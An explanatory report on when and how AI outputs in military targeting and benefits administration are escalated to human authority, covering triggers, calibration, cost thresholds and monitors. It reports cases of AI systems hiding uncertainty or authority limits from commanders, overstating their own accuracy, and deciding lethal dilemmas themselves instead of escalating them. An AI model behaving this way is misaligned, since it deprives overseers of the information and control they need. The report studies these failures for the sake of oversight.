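# Escalating uncertain or contested AI outputs to human authority in military and government work

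## What an escalation path is and where AI outputs meet human authority

Armed forces and government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft assessments, propose targets, flag suspected fraud and recommend decisions. Much of this software is decision support, which informs or recommends a decision but does not carry it out. Some outputs are ambiguous, some conflict with rules that bind the organisation, and some draw objections from people who believe they are wrong. An escalation path is the set procedure for passing a doubtful or disputed AI output to a person with authority to decide on it.

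In this report, escalating an output means moving a question about it up through an organisation, much as a bank clerk refers an unusual loan to the branch manager. Soldiers and diplomats more often use "escalation" for the growth of a conflict, as when a border incident turns into a war.

An escalation path needs a trigger, a condition under which the system or its user must escalate an output. It also needs a deciding authority, the person or office empowered by law, command or delegation to settle the question. After the trigger, a reviewer often examines the output before it reaches the deciding authority, and may or may not have the power to decide on it. For example, a lawyer acting as reviewer might advise that a strike would be unlawful, and the commander, as the deciding authority, would then cancel it.

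### Two examples and three triggers

In one invented case, a military headquarters uses a staff assistant, a program that runs on a language model, to search reports and imagery and propose targets. It proposes a walled compound as a weapons store, but the newest image behind the proposal is three years old. In a second invented case, a benefits agency uses software to compare claims with other records. The software flags a claimant for fraud because a second person's payments go into her bank account. A member of staff has to decide whether to put the compound on the target list in the first case, and whether to stop the claimant's payments in the second.

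Both outputs are ambiguous because the evidence supports more than one reading. The compound may still hold weapons, or it may have become a clinic. The shared account may mean that one person is collecting two benefits under two names, or that a woman looks after her mother's money. Software often expresses this kind of doubt as a confidence score, and an organisation can set a threshold and send outputs that score below it to a person.

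An output can also be clear and still conflict with doctrine or law. Suppose fresh imagery confirms that the compound holds weapons, but the compound adjoins a hospital, and the orders for the operation reserve any such target for a more senior commander. Or suppose the claimant did commit fraud, and the software recommends stopping her payments today although the statute entitles her to two weeks' notice. More evidence would not help in either case. Each has to go to someone who can interpret the rule or has the rank to apply it, whereas the old image had to go to an analyst with newer pictures.

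The remaining trigger is output beyond the system's assigned role, which is the tasks, data, tools and kinds of conclusion it is authorised to handle. The staff assistant would exceed a role limited to finding targets if it also recommended a weapon and a time of attack. The benefits software would exceed a role limited to matching accounts if it concluded that the claimant had an undeclared partner. Such a conclusion may be correct and lawful, but nobody has authorised the system to reach it.

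Limits on data alone will not catch every case of this kind. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical system with permission to read maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans. When a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system combines these permitted sources into an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose broader limits for the Brazilian armed forces. They would vary a system's access and freedom of action by type of work, so that tactical software could only issue alerts and suggestions. They would also have the system flag "task drift", a departure from the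 authorised objective, for human review. Lee's system would probably pass that check too, since it only answered the question. Its role would have to explicitly exclude that kind of assessment.

A fourth source of disputes is a person who contests the output. An intelligence officer may remember that the compound changed hands, and the claimant knows whose money is in her account. These facts may not appear in any record, so an output can be confident, lawful and within the assigned role and still be wrong. An escalation path that opens only when the software detects a problem excludes these people. The claimant at least learns that her payments have stopped and can complain. People living beside the compound will normally not know about the proposal, so they depend on someone inside the headquarters to question it.

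The triggers work only if the doubt, the rule or the limit is still visible when the output reaches a person, and language models often leave it out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step of US military planning in which a staff reads the whole file and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten scenarios, a model received ten to twelve synthetic documents, some deliberately unconfirmed or inconsistent, and wrote a brief. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that could be answered from a single document and 33% of those that called for inference. About six in ten failures were omissions.

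Each brief also made about four mistakes of kinds the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a moderate-confidence attribution as confirmed fact. In one scenario, a US force has orders to protect Cuban civilians and separate orders to prepare plans for regime change, which only the national leadership can put into effect. A brief that merges the two tasks drops that limit on the force's authority and presents regime change as ordered when nobody has yet decided on it. A commander who reads only the brief will find no sentence marked as doubtful. In nine other cases, a model's content filter cut the brief off mid-sentence without any message to the reader.

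These scores do not show that models do worse than officers, because the benchmark includes no human-written briefs. The four planners who checked the grading agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For an escalation path, though, the kind of failure matters more than the rate. For example, a rule about old imagery can take effect on a three-year-old image only if the staff assistant reports the image's age.

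### Where such systems are in use

The best-known military system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War). It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user selects one, sees which strike assets are nearby and compares them by constraints such as time to strike, all in one interface. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

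Every US combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to all Marine Corps commands, including reserves. It also reports defence officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within the first 96 hours of this year's campaign. That is about one target every three minutes, but many staffs work in parallel, so the average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on a given target. Maven's uses now extend well beyond targeting to logistics, force readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

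In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting line in the defence budget. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) saw a fundamental difference between software that produces targets for humans to review and software from which a command directs its operations. When software hands targets over for review, staff can stop a doubtful one at the handover, but if a command directs its operations from Maven, the escalation path would need a stopping point within Maven itself.

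The department is also adding agents, programs that pursue a task over several steps and choose their own tools. Its Agent Network, announced in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and presents commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War states that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. For office work, staff have GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the portal began with Google's Gemini and added two competing models in August. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool on the same portal that lets personnel build agents for unclassified work by describing them in ordinary language. Whoever writes that description also sets much of the agent's role, perhaps without thinking of that as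 granting authority.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy behind this expansion in a memorandum signed on 9 January 2026. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) launches seven projects, including Agent Network and GenAI.mil, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, so a command that has tested its triggers on one model may soon be running another. The memorandum sets out an escalation path for refusals to share data. An office that denies a request from the chief digital and AI officer has seven days to justify the denial to an under secretary, who resolves the matter or takes it to the Deputy Secretary. The unclassified text has no comparable procedure for a doubtful AI output.

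Congress has put more weight on control. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, as summarised by Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, requires a department-wide policy on AI security and governance and a team to write standards for model performance, testing and ethical use. Courtney judges that neither the act nor the memorandum gives the individual services enough guidance to carry out both.

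Civil agencies use such tools too. A Pentagon team worked with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military on an agent that writes spot reports, short accounts of an event, for the White House's World Cup task force. According to MeriTalk, the agent cut the reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Officials act on what these reports contain, so a report can lead fairly directly to a decision about a person.

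### Which human, with what information and what power

When people raise concerns about these systems, officials usually answer that a human decides. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The common phrase is "a human in the loop", which covers people with very different information and authority. In the headquarters of the first example, that human might be the analyst who accepts the assistant's proposal, the targeting officer who adds it to a list or the commander who approves the strike. The analyst may see the date of the image, while the commander sees only a line on the list. In the benefits agency, a caseworker may see a fraud score without the shared account behind it, and may have no power to lift the flag even if she thinks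 it is wrong.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the phrase too thin and propose four properties instead. Authorised staff should be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow. They should also be able to see which model, data and rules shaped it. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases should go automatically to a higher level of review, and no output should by itself set off force or coercion. Wei and Shu also want the state to own the software that holds the escalation rules, because a supplier could otherwise change those rules with an update. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no trial of the design. It also covers only authorised staff and leaves out the benefits claimant.

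Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that even a well-placed human may have too little left to judge. She is concerned about agents that merge battlefield data, because they take over both initiative (which sensor to consult next, when to ask a person) and interpretation. In one of her examples, a radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38. The agent infers that both measured the same vehicle and does not flag two contacts. The inference is probably right, but the person at the screen may never learn that the readings disagreed. The staff assistant could likewise reconcile the old image with a newer, vaguer report and deliver one confident line.

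Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion in lethal settings, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far any of them has done so. Using agents this way differs from commanders' long-standing reliance on staff to interpret information first, because a commander can question a staff officer, and the officer answers for what he left out. A rule that preserved the conflicting readings and sent large discrepancies to an analyst would restore some of that scrutiny and accountability, but would give up some of the speed that forces want from the agents.

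### Authority and delegation

Authority, in this setting, is the recognised power to settle a question for the organisation. Its holder can delegate tasks and some of the power itself. A commander may have a staff officer check proposed targets, and may also let the officer approve certain kinds. The head of a benefits agency may let caseworkers suspend small payments but require them to refer large ones. The commander and the agency head must still account for the resulting decisions and for having entrusted them to those people on those terms. Software can perform a task but cannot be held to account, so the people who assigned the task and acted on the result remain answerable.

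Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That rules out blaming the software but leaves open how responsibility is divided between the operator and the commanders. By Lyngaas's account, the law doesn't settle this either. It makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate" human judgement without defining it.

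Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. The context was the February 2026 strike on an Iranian school, in which any role of AI remains unclear. To answer that question, a commander or the commander's advisers must know where the intelligence came from. A commander who approved the compound as a target without learning the age of the image would still be answerable for the strike. The analyst who saw the date might have had no duty to pass it on unless an escalation trigger required it.

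## Deciding when an output is too uncertain to act on

Nearly every AI output is uncertain to some degree, and an organisation that escalated all of them would get little use from the software. The usual solution is to escalate an output when its estimated probability of being correct falls below a set threshold. The threshold is simple to calculate, but it works only if the estimate is accurate, and some kinds of doubt may not show up in the estimate at all.

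### Four kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an officer asks the staff assistant whether the walled compound is active. "Active" could mean that anyone uses the compound or that an armed group does. The assistant's answer may be well supported for one meaning when the officer intended the other. Someone has to ask the officer which he meant, because new imagery would not resolve the ambiguity.

An output's sources may be out of date, such as a three-year-old image, or they may conflict, as when a recent report of a clinic contradicts an older report of weapons. These cases should go to an analyst, who can order new images or judge which source was better placed to know.

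A case can also be unfamiliar, meaning unlike any on which the system has been checked. If testers used only isolated farm compounds, nobody knows how reliable a score of 90% is for a building in a crowded city. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was told to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then to give each one a probability of success. The probabilities were far too high. The selection may explain part of the gap, because choosing problems by the model's own ratings favors those it has overrated.

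The remaining kind of uncertainty is low confidence in the answer. The question is clear, the pictures are recent and the type of building is familiar, but a weapons store and a builder's yard look similar from above, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance of weapons. A threshold suits this kind best because the organisation can check the 70% estimate against a record of similar cases.

Models often give a definite answer when the question does not allow one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included underspecified questions, false premises and outdated information, for which a model should withhold a definite answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models tested are now more than a year old. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*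 (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

An organisation can check for some kinds of doubt separately from the assistant's confidence score. It can require the assistant to list the possible readings of a question and give the date of its newest source, and it can compare each case with the range of cases its testers covered. It can also set rules that don't depend on a probability, such as "escalate if the newest image is more than six months old".

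### Why likelihood and confidence must stand apart

US intelligence agencies had to find ways to state doubt long before they had language models. Their common rules for written analysis are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The director approved the directive again in June 2023. Amendments since 2015 concern annual training and the official who hears analysts' complaints.

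The directive separates two things that everyday speech runs together. Likelihood is the chance that an event or development will occur. Confidence is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range of probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
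| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A report must not state a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

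Separating an estimate's probability from the strength of its evidence helps determine who should review it first. Two reports might both put the chance of weapons in a compound at 70%, one based on dozens of recent images and the other on a single old one. Another image would barely change the first estimate, but it could move the second to 10% or 95%. The first can go to the commander, who decides whether 70% is high enough for the purpose, but the second should go to an analyst before any commander sees it.

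Software usually shows a single number labeled "confidence". In machine learning, that means the estimated probability that the answer is right, which is much closer to what the directive calls likelihood. An intelligence officer who reads "confidence: 70%" could take it as a comment on the sources. The staff assistant would do better to report the probability in one sentence and the state of the evidence in another, including the causes of uncertainty that the directive asks analysts to note, such as gaps in knowledge and the age of the information.

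The directive has not settled the matter even among human analysts. The National Intelligence University (NIU) criticised it in a paper based on information up to April 2019, which ODNI released in 2024. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this judgement is moderate. Calling the invasion almost certain with low confidence is nonsensical, presumably because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. Likelihood and confidence are therefore distinct but not independent. NIU also found that the directive had never defined its confidence levels, that agencies used different criteria for them, and that senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence. The current text lists what confidence may be based on but still does not define high, moderate or low confidence.

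The directive binds the intelligence agencies and does not cover purely law-enforcement information or benefit claims. It applies to some AI work in intelligence, because ODNI's *ICD 505*, a directive on AI, refers questions of analytic bias back to it. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the directive's standards suit an age of scarce, secret information and long written reports. That criticism is fair about format, but a commander who reads one line on a target list still needs to know how probable the claim is and how good the evidence is, arguably more than the reader of a long report does.

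### Deriving the threshold

An organisation that acts on an output risks paying for an error, while one that escalates pays for a person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from these two costs. Let p be the probability that the output is right. Acting on it leads to an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. Escalating costs one review whether the output is right or wrong. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

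cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of review / cost of error).

If a caseworker needs 10 minutes to review a match from the benefits software and a wrong match takes staff 200 minutes to correct, the threshold is 1 − 10/200, or 95%. Acting without review on an output with a 97% chance of being right would lead to an average of 6 minutes of corrections. That is less time than the review takes, so the agency should act on the output. At 90%, the average rises to 20 minutes, so the agency should send the output to the caseworker.

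This assumes that the caseworker never errs. To allow for errors, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) replaces the 1 in the formula with the reviewer's chance of being right. If the caseworker errs 3% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.97 − 0.05, or 92%. At that threshold, escalating and acting have the same expected loss of time. Escalating takes 10 minutes plus 3% of 200, or 16 minutes, and acting on the output loses 8% of 200, also 16 minutes.

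Under the same formula, a less accurate reviewer should see fewer cases. If a caseworker errs 15% of the time, the threshold drops to 80%. That is the cheapest policy only if the agency has nobody better, and the agency would do well to train the reviewer or allow more than 10 minutes per case. The agency must also measure the error rate on escalated cases, which tend to be hard. In a test Shaikh ran with two coding models, the stronger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the weaker one had failed. Human reviewers may show a similar drop, and they may also defer to the machine.

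One threshold may not be enough, because some of an agency's errors do more harm than others. If wrongly stopping a payment loses the agency 200 minutes and missing a fraud loses it 50, the software needs 95% confidence to act on a finding of fraud but only 80% to act on a finding that the claim is sound.

Whatever threshold the agency adopts, the software needs a numerical probability to compare with it. The directive's "very likely" covers 80% to 95%, so an output with that label could fall on either side of a 92% threshold. Models also interpret such words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability and found that "possible", which is not on the directive's list, varied most, as it does among people.

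Some organisations set a target error rate instead of assigning a value to each error. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a system that helps sales staff prepare quotes. The system uses thresholds chosen to meet a target error rate, and a person carries out the last stage of review. A benefits agency could likewise decide that no more than 2% of the outputs it acts on without review may be wrong. It would still have to justify the 2%, but it could explain that figure to the public more easily than a ratio of minutes.

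### The load on reviewers

Suppose the benefits software produces 1,000 outputs a day and 30% fall below the threshold. At 10 minutes each, the 300 reviews take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. This would occupy more than six people for a full eight-hour day. If the reviewers are always right, the reviews save time overall if more than 15 of the 300 outputs are wrong, because 15 errors at 200 minutes each would also take 3,000 minutes.

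An agency with three reviewers has 24 hours of reviewing time a day. At ten minutes each, they can complete 144 reviews and leave 156 outputs waiting, with another 300 due the next morning, or they can give each output less than five minutes. Both options change the numbers in the formula, because a queue adds the harm from delay to every review and hurried reviewers make more mistakes.

The agency could also lower the threshold until staff can handle the review load. That may be reasonable, but it means more errors, which claimants would bear. The decision should therefore be made by someone accountable for it, not by a technician who adjusts a setting to clear a queue and has no authority to accept those errors.

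### Whether the probability can be trusted

The formula requires calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence should be right. If a system overstates its accuracy by 5 percentage points, a 95% threshold lets through outputs that have only a 90% chance of being right. The agency would then lose an average of 20 minutes to errors for each output that just meets the threshold, when reviewing it would have taken 10 minutes.

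Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A system that gives every output 90%, and is right nine times in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to tell good outputs from bad. A threshold of 95% would escalate every output, and a threshold of 85% would escalate none. The mathematical model that Khaitan and colleagues tested had roughly the opposite fault. Its probabilities were much too high, but more often than not it gave higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve. This fault is easier to repair, because an agency that has checked enough past outputs can correct the scores before it applies a threshold. It may find, for example, that outputs scored at 95% are right 80% of the time.

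The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the answers, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newest Google models tested.

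Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, both at 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but these two models' scores are equal after rounding. The five failures are stronger evidence that accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was less accurate than the best model but scored almost as well, at 0.105.

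The benchmark also contained questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models mostly gave their answers to these a 25% chance of being right, the same as a pure guess. This is more encouraging than the AbstentionBench results. Explicitly asking a model for a probability may bring out doubt that an ordinary question does not, although the two benchmarks used different models and questions.

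Good scores on easy work may not carry over to hard work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 financial questions about a folder of documents, and five of them also took a simple chart-reading quiz. On the quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98% and its accuracy was 97%. On the financial questions, its accuracy was 83% when the folder held only the relevant documents and 79% when it held all the documents. All six models were less accurate with the full folder, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. On questions that took five linked look-ups in the full folder, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, warns that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. He also reports that several of his conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scored answers.

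His results suggest that running out of searches could be a trigger for escalation, one that an agency can log without asking the model how sure it is. In the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of searches on a fifth of the questions and had to answer with what it had found. Those answers were right 44% of the time, against 88% for the rest. There were only about 25 of these answers, though, and the gap was smaller for Claude Fable 5.

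### What models do when the choice is theirs

Many systems let the model decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make that choice in civilian tasks: predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement or escalate it. In the main runs, it also received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that type of case, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

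The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, meaning that the fitted line for those two predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Under the cost formula, a threshold of 53% suits a task in which an error costs about twice as much as a review. The benefits example, where that ratio is 20, needs a threshold of 95%. The closely related GPT-5-nano had an implicit threshold of 91%, so an agency that swapped it with GPT-5-mini to save money could unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

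The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment. A benefits agency would therefore need to check calibration separately for each type of claim.

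The researchers then tried to bring the models' choices into line with the formula. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a review, for a threshold of 75%, and counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told that an error costs four times as much | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
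| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even with both kinds of help, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight, and the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, did better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that took the accuracy from the hint and compared the two costs. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which they had left out of training.

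That near-perfect result depended on the hint, which supplied the probability. Without it, the trained model got about 84% right across all the cost ratios, and only 48% to 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic on it. The training had taught the model to apply the formula but not to judge its own accuracy, so an agency that wants the near-perfect result has to supply measured accuracy for each type of case.

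These were binary tasks with fixed penalties, and the models were mostly small or are now old. In the loan task, "correct" also meant agreeing with what lenders had decided, so a model could score well by repeating their mistakes. A military headquarters can't infer from these results which threshold its own model follows, but they do show that two models with similar accuracy can behave very differently, and that it can measure the difference before deploying one.

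### Asking for help before the work is finished

So far the choice to escalate has come after the output. An agent that works in steps could also stop partway and hand over the task. Shaikh treats this as a problem of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics concerned with when to stop gathering information and act. In his design, a weaker model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success, updated by Bayes' rule, and can pass the task to a stronger model at any step. Suppose the chance of success starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. If the next step produces a sign that is twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%.

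At each step, the agent compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from taking one more step and then choosing again. Shaikh proves that the policy that minimizes loss is always a threshold, which can change from step to step, on the simplifying assumption that the signs are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed. At the last step, the threshold equals the formula for a fallible reviewer. In his simulation of 40 steps, the final threshold was 75%, but the earlier ones were only 2% to 8%, because one more step added little loss and might resolve the doubt. By this logic, the staff assistant should usually search again after a poor first result before it interrupts an analyst. If every step adds a large loss, the best policy can be to hand over at once. An agent that alters records or sends messages as it works may be in that position, since its next step could do harm.

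The paper's central result is a limit on the loss from poor calibration. At the threshold where acting and escalating have equal expected loss, a faulty estimate adds at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate its evidence allows. Improving the estimate therefore matters more than refining the rule that uses it. To show why, Shaikh added cases to the simulation in which the agent was wrong but every sign looked good. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of tasks escalated fell from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help. No threshold on the same score can catch such errors.

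His test with real models was small: 257 programming tasks, one pair of models and one run. Stopping early reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computing than a method that let the weaker model finish before deciding. The test used a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether a changing one would work better. A stronger model can pick up half-finished work at once, but a person has to read it first, so each interruption takes more time.

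### Outputs that must go to a person whatever the score

The benefits example counted an error as 200 minutes of staff time. That figure leaves out the harm to the claimant who cannot pay her rent. An agency could add an amount for that harm, but the formula would still offset it against staff time saved, as if the agency's gain made up for the claimant's loss.

The formula gives no usable threshold when an error can kill someone. Suppose a headquarters treated a civilian's death as equal to 100,000 minutes of staff time, roughly one official's working year. Nobody would defend so low a figure, yet with a 10-minute review it already produces a threshold of 99.99%. Testers would need about 30,000 cases without an error to confirm that a system reaches that level, because n error-free cases show, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is below about 3 in n. Few commands will have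 that many verified cases of the right type, and a higher figure would require even more. Only outputs with scores close to 100% would skip review, and confident errors also have scores that high.

Some military AI outputs cannot have a meaningful confidence score. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, and an analyst can later check the system's answer. What an enemy commander intends, or which plan is best, is a mystery. A plan that fails may still have been the best available, and one that succeeds may have rested on bad reasoning, so an organisation has no record of right and wrong answers from which to calibrate a score. Pfaff concludes that commanders should judge how well people and software work together in a given environment. A simpler consequence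 for escalation rules is that a probability attached to a plan should never exempt the plan from review.

A command cannot rely on a model to escalate decisions because the stakes are high, either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models they tested dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Most of the models escalated nearly every dilemma, but Qwen3.5-9B escalated only 68% and decided the rest itself.

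These outputs need an escalation rule based on their consequences. In addition to the triggers that come from doctrine and law, a headquarters could require a person to decide on every proposal to use force, and a benefits agency could do the same for every proposal to stop a claimant's income. The score would still help decide which cases a reviewer sees first, but the reviewer should also see the less likely reading. Under Directive 203, analysts should assess alternatives, particularly when an improbable event could have a large effect, and a 3% chance that the compound is a clinic is clearly such a case.

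The strongest objection is that delay can also kill. A crew with seconds to respond to an incoming missile cannot wait for a 10-minute review, and a rule that ignored this would be dangerous. But the formula still doesn't work, because lives are at risk whether the crew acts or waits, and there is no way to compare them. Someone with authority therefore has to decide in advance what the crew may do when there is no time to ask.

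Most targeting is slower than that, and reviewing every proposal may be feasible. At 10 minutes each, reviewing the more than 2,000 targets that officials claim for the first four days in Iran would take at least 333 hours, or about ten people working an eight-hour shift each day. If a proper review takes an hour, it would take more than sixty people. When every proposal must be reviewed, a command that runs short of staff has no threshold to lower, so it has to find more reviewers or approve fewer targets.

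## Detecting conflict with doctrine, law or the system's assigned role

To find out whether an output conflicts with a rule, a person or a program has to compare it with the written rule, because a confidence score does not show such conflicts. What staff should do next depends on how firmly the rule binds them.

### Law, orders and doctrine

Law binds everyone in an organisation, including its head. Under the law of armed conflict, as Lyngaas summarises it, commanders must minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. No superior can release them from that duty. In the benefits agency, a statute that gives claimants two weeks' notice binds both the caseworker and the head of the agency. If an output conflicts with the law, nobody in the organisation can approve it. The only question to escalate is whether the conflict is real, and it should go to a lawyer.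 In US commands, these lawyers are judge advocates, military attorneys who work alongside the staff.

Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and how military units may use force. They must stay within the law, but they are often stricter for political or military reasons. For example, the law might permit a strike on a weapons store near a border, while the rules of engagement reserve that decision for a senior commander because the neighbouring state could enter the war. A subordinate must obey such a rule as he would obey the law, but whoever issued the rule can change it or grant an exception. When an AI output conflicts with the rule, staff can therefore either drop the output or ask for permission.

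Doctrine is an armed force's published teaching on how to plan and fight. US commanders follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require something else. Suppose doctrine advises keeping some units in reserve, and the staff assistant drafts a plan that commits every unit at once. The plan may be reckless, or the situation may justify it. The software should send the plan forward with the departure from doctrine marked, so that the commander knows the plan is unusual but can still choose it. Blocking the plan would treat guidance as law. A commander who accepts the plan should give a reason. An agency's casework manual has a similar standing where it describes usual practice rather than a legal duty.

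Departmental policy, such as DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, is also binding, but the department can rewrite it. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, which is hard to check. Software can check whether two weeks have passed, but not whether a commander's judgement was appropriate or a further precaution was feasible. For standards like these, it can confirm only that the right person considered the question, for instance that a lawyer's review was on file before the compound went on the target list.

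Whoever loads rules into a checking system should label each one as law, order, policy or doctrine. Otherwise an officer who sees "rule violated" cannot tell whether to stop, ask permission or use his judgement.

### How a written rule becomes a check

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn such rules into a software monitor, placed between a language-model agent that proposes actions and the software that carries them out. An armed force usually cannot retrain a commercial model it buys, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version. The force can still control the model's connections to other systems, and the same monitor works with any model.

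The method splits each rule into up to three kinds of check:

- Place checks cover both terrain and computer networks. They can measure how far a landing zone is from a threat, or find out whether a casualty's medical record could reach a partner's computer that is not allowed to hold it.
- Time checks cover the order of events and the time between them, such as whether an official approved the release of a record beforehand and recently enough.
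- Text checks cover free-text fields, which may contain something that the structured fields leave out.

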